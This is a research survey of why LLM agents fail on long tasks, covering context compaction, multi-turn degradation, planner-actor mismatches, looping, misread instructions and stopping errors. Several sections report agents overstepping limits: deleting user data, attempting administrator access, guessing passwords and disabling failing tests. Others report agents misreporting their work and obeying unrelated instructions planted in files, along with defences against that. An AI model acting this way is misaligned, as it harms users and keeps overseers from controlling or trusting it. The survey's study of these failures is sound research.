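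A larger context window would help with the long list but wouldn't have stopped the agent from opening the wrong page. The categories also overlap, since a constraint can disappear from the input or remain there and have no effect.

Even a complete trajectory may not show which of these happened. The agent in the detergent run went wrong at its fifth step, when its context window was probably far from full. But some scaffolds send the model only part of the history, so the agent's earlier note may never have reached the model again. A researcher would need the exact input to each model call to find out.

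### What summaries leave out

Many scaffolds handle a full context window by compaction: a language model summarises the conversation so far, and the agent continues from the summary. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). The summary can compress even the most recent findings so heavily that the agent has to work them out again.

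Researchers can use compaction to test what happens when information leaves the input. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) forced compaction at thresholds of 160,000 to 380,000 tokens in models with million-token context windows. Benchmark scores barely changed. But in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

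These results are consistent if benchmark tasks keep most of the information an agent needs outside the conversation. An agent that forgets how a program works can read the code again. But a user's request to leave a certain file alone may exist only in a chat message, and if the summary omits it, the agent can't look it up. Benchmark scores could therefore make compaction look safer than it is in ordinary use.

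Saving the full conversation to a file before compaction did not consistently beat the default summary. This isn't surprising when the agent has forgotten a rule, because it has little reason to search the file for that rule.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an email example in which the summary of the agent's context leaves out the user's constraint and describes the task simply as deleting promotional and spam messages. An agent that follows this summary perfectly could delete something the user wanted to keep, and its later steps would look sensible to anyone who saw only the summary. The paper proposes extracting constraints and storing them separately from the summary.

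Agents can also break constraints that are still in their context. *Governance Decay* (2026) contrasts compaction with Gamage's finding that models increasingly break instructions about what not to do as a conversation gets longer. Gamage attributes this to attention spread too thinly over a long input. Keeping a rule in the text may therefore not be enough, and for serious risks it is safer if the scaffold blocks the forbidden action.

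### Information that arrives in pieces

A model can also do badly even when everything it needs is in the conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared how 15 models did on the same tasks when the full instructions came in a single message and when they came in pieces over several turns. Performance was an average of 30% to 40% lower when the instructions came in pieces, and strong models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, lost about as much as small ones.

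The models did not show the same loss when the researchers joined the pieces into one message, so splitting the instructions had not removed information. Giving the models more computation for reasoning did not prevent the problem. These tests used old models in conversations rather than agent runs, but real users often reveal their requirements gradually.

### Learning from one's own mistakes, in the wrong way

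Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of a long input. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

All but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first step. Yet even for the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns also declined, whereas the compounding formula is based on constant accuracy. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so carrying forward a wrong total did not count as a new error.

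The researchers then changed the model's earlier answers in the history so that a chosen share were wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which shows the effect of length. Adding errors lowered accuracy further. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that the model continues the pattern in its context, including a pattern of wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained errors.

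Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Most leading agents now use reasoning models, so this problem may matter less than it did in 2025. Removing earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason first, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

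An early mistake can hurt an agent even without self-conditioning. In real work, a wrong step may delete a file or send the agent to the wrong page, which makes the next step harder even if the agent reasons about it flawlessly. This doesn't happen in the running sum, where a wrong total leaves the next addition just as easy.

### Two readings of the same board

Some scaffolds divide a long task between a planner, which sets the next sub-goal, and an actor, which carries it out. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how such pairs fail. It used 200 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and 150 levels of MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and obstacles. Both agents had to describe the board in a fixed format, and a program compared their descriptions.

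In one run, the planner correctly located a box directly above the player and gave the actor instructions to move left and then up, so that the player would end up beside the box. The actor wrongly identified the square above as empty, so it moved up without first moving left and pushed the box against a wall.

GPT-5.6 Sol classified the failed runs. It found incompatible descriptions of the board in 85.0% of them and departures from the assigned sub-goal in 31.1%, with some runs showing both. It labeled 8.4% "low capability".

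The 8.4% may understate how many failures better abilities would prevent, because the judge used "low capability" only when it had found neither of the other two problems. For example, an actor that misreads a picture and mistakes a box for an empty square lacks ability by most standards, but its run counts under mismatch.

Much of the mismatch came from reading the screenshots. The table shows results for two models that each played both roles, first with screenshots and then with a text description of the same board.

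| Model in both roles | Input | Handoffs with a mismatch | Actor's description fully correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Picture | 26.5% | 76.4% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Text | 9.6% | 91.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Picture | 41.6% | 45.4% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Text | 2.5% | 98.5% | 85.7% |

The models played these games with reasoning turned off, which probably made misreadings more common. The division into planner and actor also explains only some of the disagreement. When GPT-5.6 Sol described the same picture repeatedly, its answers differed in roughly 38% of comparisons within the same role and 46% of comparisons between the two roles.

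The 85.0% is also less striking because a run needs only one mismatch to count. At a mismatch rate of 41.6% per handoff, 93% of runs with five handoffs would contain at least one mismatch if handoffs were independent. Among runs in which the actor followed every sub-goal, including successful runs, 82.9% had a mismatch, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence that a run will fail.

Experiments with the same agents give better evidence that misreadings cause failures. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave accurate facts about the board to a GPT-5.6 Sol planner and a GPT-5.6 Terra actor during Sokoban runs. The success rate rose from 47.2% to 84.1%, a reduction of about 70% in failures. This shows how much correct information helped the pair, but not how much agreement between the two models mattered.

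To test agreement more directly, the researchers told both agents which parts of their descriptions conflicted, without saying which was right, and let them look again. Success on MiniGrid rose from 38.6% to 54.4%. When the agents were asked for new answers without being told about the conflict, success was only 36.1%, so extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. But on ordinary desktop tasks, the same method beat the better of two standard approaches by at most one percentage point. Disagreement about the current state seems to matter much more in puzzles where a wrong push can't be undone than in these desktop tasks.

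### Web agents that go round in circles

Wang, Gooding and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, examined failures on WebArena-Lite, a test of agents that use simulated websites. Their analyser, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each failed run one of four labels:

- **Wrong termination:** the agent stopped with an incorrect answer.
- **Stuck midway:** it repeated the same action or a short sequence of actions.
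- **No reasonable attempt:** it reached the right page but didn't try to finish, or it gave up or went astray almost immediately.
- **Other:** none of these applied.

Getting stuck midway was the largest category for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for two versions of the smaller Gemma model, with 42% to 49% of failures. The analyser matched human labels on 37 of 40 test cases, including all ten stuck runs. The label therefore seems reliable, but repetition is easy to recognise, and identifying it does little to explain its cause. An agent may repeat a click because it has forgotten the first one, because the button doesn't work, or because it can't find a better option.

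To look for causes, the analyser compared each failed run with successful runs on the same task and marked the first important difference. For a loop, it marked the step where the loop began. This is how it traced the failed search for "The Chair" to a wrong link. The method can mislead when a task has several good solutions, since an agent's steps may differ from those in the successful runs and still lead towards the answer.

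Wang, Gooding and colleagues attribute the loops mainly to poor planning. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of intermediate goals and had it check at each step which ones it had reached. Its success rate rose by about ten percentage points. The list supplied a plan, but it may also have helped the agent remember its progress, so the gain doesn't show whether the original problem was poor planning or poor memory.

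### Why the published shares differ so much

Depending on the study, losing track is either a minor problem or the main reason agents fail. The figures measure very different things:

| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Recent messages drop out and an agent returns to an earlier state | 2.8% of labels |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | Needed information no longer fits in memory | 2.2% of Claude's failed runs, 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's |
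| Zhao and colleagues | The agent ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% of failed runs |
| Wang, Gooding and colleagues | The agent gets stuck repeating actions | 42% to 49% of failed runs |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Two agents describe the same board differently at least once | 85.0% of failed runs |

The low figures come mostly from labels that require information to be missing, while the high ones come from labels for behaviour that lost context might explain but so might other causes. For example, an agent can keep repeating the same steps even when it remembers everything, and two agents can disagree about a board on the first move, before there is any context to lose.

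The rule for choosing a label also affects the count for each type of failure. An early mistake that later steps build on starts as another kind of error, so a judge that labels the first error will seldom use a category for accumulated mistakes. This may be why HORIZON's judge found history error accumulation in only 0.1% of operating-system failures and nowhere else. Forgetting can be undercounted in the same way. Wang, Bai and colleagues point out that an agent may make a bad plan because it has forgotten a constraint. If the judge records only the bad plan, the run counts only as a planning error.

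## Why do agents misread or ignore instructions?

An agent can go against its user's wishes even when it has forgotten nothing and the instruction is still in front of it. This can happen in three ways, and Tang and colleagues found examples of each in their study of real coding sessions:

- **The request was ambiguous.** The developer who wanted buttons to move between pages, and got a page that scrolls forever, had asked only "could we paginate?"
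- **The agent misunderstood a clear request.** A developer asked why one slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.
- **The agent understood a clear rule and broke it.** Some developers told agents to mark tasks as done only after approval. The agents kept marking them anyway, even after repeated reminders.

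An agent can resolve an ambiguous request by asking the user or by looking for the answer in the project. Neither step helps when an agent breaks a rule it already knows. In that case, a scaffold that blocks the forbidden action is more likely to work.

It is often hard to tell from a trajectory which of the three happened, because a trajectory records the agent's actions but not how it understood its instructions. In one session, an agent setting up passwordless logins changed a cloud configuration and destroyed existing users' data. After the developer protested, it made changes that would have deleted the accounts again. Tang and colleagues label this a violation of an explicit constraint, but they describe the constraint as one the agent should have inferred once the data loss was visible. The first deletion therefore looks like a missed requirement, and only the later changes look like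 a broken rule.

### From 20,574 sessions to 16,118 episodes

About 12,200 of the sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, and about 8,300 at the command line, mostly with Claude Code. The sessions come from 1,639 public repositories and date from September 2024 to April 2026.

Tang and colleagues use "misalignment" for any breakdown that a developer visibly corrected or objected to, including a deployment command that failed because the agent used the wrong syntax for the developer's command line. As in the MAST taxonomy, the term implies nothing about the agent's goals.

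GPT-5.4 searched for these episodes by reading each session as a whole, since an objection often refers to an instruction several messages earlier. It recorded each breakdown with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each record, and kept 16,118 of the 29,896 records.

Many of the rejected records were criticisms of an agent for something the developer hadn't complained about. Another 36% were claims that the agent had failed to act, although it might have acted outside the chat log. The second pass depended on detailed instructions about such errors. When the researchers removed these instructions in a test, the model kept 74% of the records instead of 56%. They read 30 of the extra records, and 27 were wrong.

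Two people then reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. To check for missed episodes, annotators rated the method's coverage of 30 sessions from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the analysis on 500 sessions and found 362 episodes, similar to the 340 that GPT-5.4 found.

These checks show that the method finds most objections that appear in the chat. They can't reveal edits that the developer rejected or fixed without saying so, or errors the developer never noticed. Unnoticed errors could do more harm than those the developer catches.

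The missing cases probably distort the shares too. Developers tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction but often fix a small bug without comment, so ignored instructions are likely to be overrepresented. The sample also includes only developers who chose to publish their logs, and they may not be typical.

### What developers objected to

| Symptom | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
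|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
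| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |
| Other | 0.34% | 0.45% | 0.12% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 30% of the episodes carry two or more labels. For example, an agent may break a constraint and then falsely report meeting it. Other researchers have tested for false reports more directly by comparing what an agent says with the state of its environment.

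The table doesn't separate ambiguous requests from clear requests that the agent misunderstood. The labelling instructions define misread intent as applying when the request left room for interpretation, so they provide no obvious label for a misunderstood clear request. The slide episode is labelled as both misread intent and doing more than the developer asked.

The causes are less certain than the symptoms.

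| Cause | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't follow a clear instruction, for no identifiable reason | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| The instruction left something out or was unclear | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
| Chose to do more than the developer asked | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
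| Lost earlier context | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| Followed its usual habits despite a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

Annotators used the most common cause label when an agent had failed to follow a clear instruction and nothing in the log showed why. Nearly three quarters of the constraint violations have this label, but it explains very little because it mostly restates the symptom. Well over half of the episodes either have this label or are marked undetermined, so they lack a specific explanation.

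In most episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. About 8.4% of episodes did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. Agents rarely corrected themselves. In 91% of the cases where the chat showed that a problem was solved, the developer had to object first. The agent fixed the problem on its own in 3% of these cases.

Broken constraints make up a larger share of the episodes at the command line, but they seem to occur less often per message there than in editors. Developers objected about 0.13 times per message in editors and 0.05 times at the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives roughly four broken constraints per 100 messages in editors and two or three at the command line. This comparison is uncertain because command-line agents often do more work per message and the two groups used different agents on different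 tasks.

Episodes that caused damage were more likely to affect outside systems, such as cloud services, when they happened at the command line (7.8%) than in editors (1.6%).

The trend over time gives some evidence on whether better models misread less. From February 2025 to April 2026, breakdowns per developer message fell, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports each made up a larger share of breakdowns. Broken constraints could still have become less frequent. For example, if breakdowns per message halved while the share of broken constraints rose from 30% to 40%, broken constraints per message would fall by a third.

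The decline is only weak evidence that better models misread less, because later months contain more command-line sessions, which have fewer objections per message. Tang and colleagues also couldn't compare models, because most logs don't record which one the developer used. The rise in the share of broken constraints is better supported, since it appears in both kinds of session. It suggests that agents have improved faster at writing code than at following rules.

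### When the request leaves something out

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, tested agents on 64 software and research tasks, using a complete and an incomplete request for each task to separate missing information from other problems. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The project's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that does exactly what the user asked will charge customers twice.

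Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The complete request states all five, while the incomplete one covers at most two, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. The agent can work out the missing requirements from the code, past records or experiments. In some other tests, such as HiL-Bench, the agent can get missing information by asking for it, but here the simulated user doesn't know it either.

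After a failed attempt, the simulated user describes a visible consequence, such as a customer who paid twice, and the agent can try again. The table shows how often the eight strongest models met all five requirements.

| Model | Complete request | Incomplete request, first attempt | Incomplete request, up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
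| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |

Every model lost between 53 and 67 percentage points on the first attempt. Models that did well on complete requests didn't reliably do better on incomplete ones. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash beat Kimi-K3 on complete requests but succeeded half as often as Kimi-K3 on incomplete ones. Making the agent write a plan before editing didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way.

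Liu and colleagues then audited 100 failed runs with incomplete requests and labeled each run with one main type of failure. The audit included runs by four smaller models that aren't in the table above.

| What went wrong | Runs |
|---|---|
| Replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
| Ran a test that showed the violation but never fixed it | 21 |
| Fixed the problem the user reported but not the rule behind it | 11 |
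| Built what the user wrongly believed was needed, although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| Never ran the experiment that would have settled the question | 5 |
| Broke a requirement that the work had already met | 4 |
| Broke down, for example by repeating the same call or running out of context | 24 |

The first five types account for 72 of the 100 runs, and all involve mishandled evidence about what the task required. The test's design partly explains this share. The project always contained the missing information, so an agent that keeps working and still fails has usually either overlooked evidence or been unable to do the work.

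Separate evidence suggests that models that failed could often do the work but didn't infer the requirement from the user's complaint. In 40% of cases where a user reported a problem, the strongest models still hadn't fixed it after two more attempts. In 84% of those cases, the same model met the requirement when the request stated it explicitly.

In one task, the user complained about duplicate entries in a nightly report. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the duplicates, but another symptom of the same problem appeared in the next review. It then resubmitted the same work twice and never met more than two of the five requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna, which has a lower overall success rate, met all five by its fourth attempt.

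Misreading may account for a larger share of failures as models improve, even as total failures fall. In the audit, 14 of the 18 runs by the smaller Qwen and Gemma models ended in a breakdown, compared with 10 of the 82 runs by the stronger models. A model that no longer gets stuck in loops can work long enough to misjudge what the user needs.

Incomplete requests are common in real work. Liu and colleagues read 100 sessions from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, and found that 56% of the opening requests omitted something that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred about half of the useful later additions from the project or the earlier conversation. Tang and colleagues trace only 15% of their episodes to unclear instructions, but the two figures are compatible because developers often add a requirement in a later message without objecting to anything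 the agent has done.

An agent should ask for clarification when the project doesn't contain the answer. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous information, and how often agents asked varied more between scaffolds than between models. A better model may therefore still guess if its scaffold gives it little reason to ask.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examined requests to manage running software systems. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when it was unclear which system the request referred to. Their behaviour changed only slightly when there were signs that a mistake would affect more of the system, although a careful engineer would be most likely to stop and ask in those cases.

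### Clear rules that agents still break

Agents break even short, specific rules, which ambiguity can't explain. They neglected a stated requirement in 14.9% of the decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues found in terminal tasks, but that figure includes both rules the agent forgot and rules it ignored.

Agents may ignore some instructions out of habit. An agent that obeys a rule might have behaved the same way without it, so its overall score for following rules can be misleadingly high. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this in *Harness-IF*. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, such as a required format for the final summary. They also ran tasks without a given rule to see what the models did by default. They used these results to label many of the rules and their own judgement to label others.

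Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, following 85.9% of the rules, while the weakest model followed 72.1%. All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed the usual default, scoring an average of 5.8 points below their overall scores. Because those rules make up about half of the overall score, the average gap between them and the other rules is about 12 points.

The absolute scores are uncertain because 87% of the verdicts relied on an LLM judge, and replacing it with another model changed many of them. But the gap also appeared in the verdicts that relied only on programs, where it averaged 13.1 points. Habit is therefore a credible cause of some broken rules. It may be much more common than the 2.4% in Tang and colleagues' table, since a chat log doesn't show what the agent would have done without the rule.

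Better models followed more rules overall, but their advantage was smaller on rules that opposed a model's default behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.4 points higher than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 across all rules, but the two were practically equal on rules that opposed the default (78.6% and 78.5%).

Many developers write standing rules in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared such files with the code changes that agents later made in real projects. For each rule, a language model wrote a program to check whether a change complied. The researchers could test 2,053 rules this way. Agents followed 54.4% of them in every relevant change, 37.3% in none, and the other 8.3% in some.

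If agents usually broke rules through occasional lapses of attention, we would expect more rules to have rates between 0% and 100%. But the evidence for each rule is thin. Half of the rules had three or fewer relevant changes, and a quarter had only one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. The checking programs were also unreliable. A researcher inspected 94 of them and found that only 67 tested the rule correctly. Many of the others required the exact example given in the file, so they would report a violation every time, even if the agent followed the rule.

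Agents' average compliance with rules about the development process was 34%, compared with 64% for rules about how to write the code. Only one category scored lower, and it had just four rules. The method leaves out many of the rules that matter most to a team, because a finished code change doesn't show whether the agent followed an instruction such as running a linter, a program that checks code for common errors.

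### Following instructions that aren't part of the task

An agent can also follow too many instructions. Files, error messages and web pages often contain instructions, and the agent has to decide which ones apply. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No More, No Less* with 89 tasks adapted from Terminal-Bench. They moved a necessary detail from the user's request to a place the agent would probably look, and put an unrelated instruction next to it.

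In one task, the user wanted to recover missing records from a database. The environment contained a note explaining that one of the database's files was corrupted and had to be repaired, next to an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used the note. GPT-5.5 and Gemini also saved the kernel version, but Claude ignored that instruction because it was "not from the user".

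Mavali and colleagues combine the two abilities in one score:

$$T = U \times R$$

$U$ is the share of runs in which the agent saw the necessary detail and completed the task, counting only tasks it could solve with the original request. $R$ is the share of runs in which it saw the unrelated instruction and didn't carry it out. An agent that ignores everything it reads has a low $U$, and one that obeys everything has a low $R$. The table shows five of the ten models.

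| Model | Original Terminal-Bench tasks solved | Used the necessary detail ($U$) | Resisted the unrelated instruction ($R$) | Combined score ($T$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

The agents' most common fault was to do the user's task and also follow a separate instruction. They were more likely to do this when the instruction resembled the task. MiniMax M2.7 resisted 88% of instructions that had no connection to the task or its surroundings, but only 50% of those written to fit the task.

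More capable models were not clearly better at this. Across the ten models, the correlation between the share of original tasks solved and the combined score, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.3. Without Claude Opus 4.7, it is about −0.3, and with so few models neither value is reliable. GPT-5.5 and Claude solved almost the same share of the original tasks, so the difference between them probably comes from how their developers trained them to treat text they find while working.

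GPT-5.5's behaviour isn't plainly unreasonable. The test forces agents to rely on text that the user didn't write, and real projects contain files of standing rules that agents are supposed to obey. Claude said it ignored the unrelated instruction because it didn't come from the user, but the helpful note didn't come from the user either. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's purpose, and following the unrelated instructions in this test did little harm.

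Agents also do unrequested work when no text misleads them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measured how often coding agents overstepped the limits of their tasks while appearing to complete them. In the worst combinations of agent and task, they made unintended changes inside functions in 59% of cases and created unrequested test or draft files in 79% of runs. A checker that tests only for the requested result would miss these changes and files.

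This makes the advice to look beyond the user's literal request risky. An agent that searches a project for unstated requirements may prevent a double charge, but it may also act on text unrelated to the task. Better judgement about relevance would help with both problems, whereas a filter that hides instructions in the environment stops the agent from following unrelated ones but also makes it more likely to miss requirements. Mavali and colleagues tested six defences against malicious text. With GPT-5.4 mini, one of them cut the share of runs in which the agent followed the unrelated instruction from 65% to 3%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 36% to 1% because the filter also removed the detail the agent needed. Another defence, which has the model judge whether text is relevant, cut the share of runs in which the agent followed the unrelated instruction to 7% and still solved 33%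 of tasks, but it worked much less well with the other two models they tested.

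## Why do agents stop too early, or fail to stop?

An agent that understands its instructions can still misjudge when to stop. It may stop before the work is done (premature termination), or continue after the task is finished or can no longer be completed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses the term "termination miss" for when an agent keeps reasoning or calling tools after giving its final answer. Together, stopping too early and not recognising when to stop made up nearly a fifth of the MAST labels.

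### How a run ends

In many scaffolds, the model's output ends the run. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed the stopping rules of 17 frameworks for building agents. Some stop when the model's text contains an agreed marker, and others stop when the model calls a "finish" tool. OpenAI's Agents SDK treats a message as the final output if it contains the right type of text and no tool call. Limits on steps or cost end the run if the model doesn't.

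If a run ends whenever the model sends a message without a tool call, the model can end it just by reporting its progress. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research task on which Qwen3.7-Max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis and some ways to test it, but no code. It said it was stopping after "Stage A" and was "ready for your next instruction", and it scored zero. The benchmark's researchers say that the agent gave up, but it may have expected a user to reply, as in an ordinary chat.

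### Runs cut off by a limit

A run that reaches a step, time or token limit ends without the agent deciding to stop. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) separated these runs from early stops. Their agents operated a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and had 50 steps per task. Five models failed 422 runs when given both screenshots and a structured description of the screen.

| How the failed run ended | One app | Several apps | Personal history | All |
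|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used all 50 steps | 14% | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| Stopped early with a score below 0.67 ("gave up") | 38% | 21% | 31% | 26% |
| Stopped early with a score of 0.67 or more ("premature stop") | 48% | 24% | 18% | 23% |

Some of the agents that used all 50 steps probably needed more steps. On tasks about the user's personal history, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 17% at step 30 to 54% at step 50, so it might have kept rising. Others were stuck. In a run with only screenshots, Opus spent its remaining steps trying to turn on a payment confirmation. Jang and colleagues didn't separate slow runs from stuck ones, because their automatic test for repeated actions also flagged harmless scrolling.

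The early-stop labels cover every failed run that ended before step 50, so an agent that worked through the whole task but got one detail wrong counts as a "premature stop". The one-app column is also based on only about 29 failed runs.

A time limit can make a model look less capable than it is. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that the same OpenAI model scored up to 29.9 percentage points lower in the scaffold Terminus-2 than in OpenAI's Codex. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap.

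### The IT-operations study

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the MAST taxonomy to agents that investigate computer outages in ITBench, a benchmark of IT work. An agent reads logs and measurements from a simulated cloud system, queries its components and tries to identify what caused the incident. The researchers labelled 310 trajectories from three models, all run in an agent built with Codex.

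| Model | Trajectories | Average recall | Failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Recall is the share of the correct answers that the agent included in its short list of suspects.

Kimi K2 had the most trouble with stopping. Sebin and colleagues report a "massive spike" in premature termination (+46%) and in being unaware of termination conditions (+43%), and say that the model often quit just before solving the problem or looped indefinitely. They don't state the baseline for these figures. They are most likely comparing Kimi's failed runs with its successful ones, because they make that comparison for all three models and describe a similar figure for Gemini (+52% for incorrect verification) in those terms.

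The study also doesn't specify whether the increases are relative or in percentage points. If premature termination appeared in 20% of Kimi's successful runs, a relative increase of 46% would put it in 29% of the failed runs, while an increase of 46 points would put it in 66%. Neither reading means that premature termination caused 46% of Kimi's failures.

Some increase in premature termination is almost guaranteed, because MAST defines it as stopping before reaching the goal, and an agent that ends its own run without solving the incident has usually done that. The agent may also have stopped long after the mistake that made the run fail. In 92% of Kimi's failed runs, the agent's actions didn't match its reasoning. In roughly a quarter of them, it drifted from the task, often because it started debugging its own scripts after a minor tool error.

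Gemini also stopped too soon, often finding the right signals and then ending the run without checking them. Sebin and colleagues discuss most of these early stops as incorrect verification rather than premature termination, so comparing models on premature termination alone would make Gemini look better at stopping than it was.

In an earlier account of the study, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) attribute the stopping errors to agents losing track of their progress. They recommend that ordinary code decide when a run ends, for example by checking that the alert has cleared. Sebin and colleagues cite earlier work in which structural changes of this kind brought improvements of up to 53%, but they don't report testing them on the IT tasks. Those tasks remained hard for newer models. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) reported that leading models scored below 50%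 on a set of incidents drawn from ITBench.

In other tests of incident repair, some agents never stopped. Dhatri C and Yashwanth, in *Executable Ground Truth*, gave six models five incidents to fix. The three models with reasoning turned on fixed all five. The three without it fixed one each and failed on the rest mainly because they never ended their runs. With just five incidents, this result only hints that reasoning helps an agent recognise when a task is finished.

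### Agents that keep going when they are stuck

An agent may carry on because its scaffold gives it no clear rule for stopping when it is stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 software repairs. The researchers added faults that only someone outside could fix, such as a read-only disk, and marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence that it needed help. Lock-in, by contrast, can be identified only in hindsight.

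In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to repair a program in a folder that only the administrator could change. The system blocked its edit. By step 5, the model had also checked who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. It then retried the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when its 80 steps ran out.

Agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs with such faults, usually within about the first ten steps. Chen and colleagues then repeated the runs, giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human and instructions on when to use it.

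| Across eight models | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended at a limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs with an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords and disabling existing tests. All of them came after the agent had sufficient evidence, but most of the agents' steps also came after that point.

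Even without the new tool, agents could end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified, so the improvement came from telling them that handing over was acceptable and giving them an obvious way to do it. This is good evidence that unclear stopping rules cause much of the wasted effort in some models. The share of Kimi K2.5's runs that ended at a limit fell by 73 percentage points. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only 19.7% of runs, but it rarely reached a limit anyway because it usually submitted unverified work.

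Making it easier to stop also led to some early stops. Some faults in the test cleared after a couple of retries, but in ten runs the agent called for help and submitted no repair. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of these runs, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards agents for completing tasks. Their experiment changed the tools and instructions but not the training, so it doesn't test that explanation.

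### Too little room, or too little confidence

An agent may also stop early because it expects to run out of room in its context window. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, observed this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and called it "context anxiety". Fortune (2025) reports that the model began to summarise its work and rush decisions as the window filled up, and that it sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room. According to Cognition, the model made this worse by running several commands at once, which filled the window faster.

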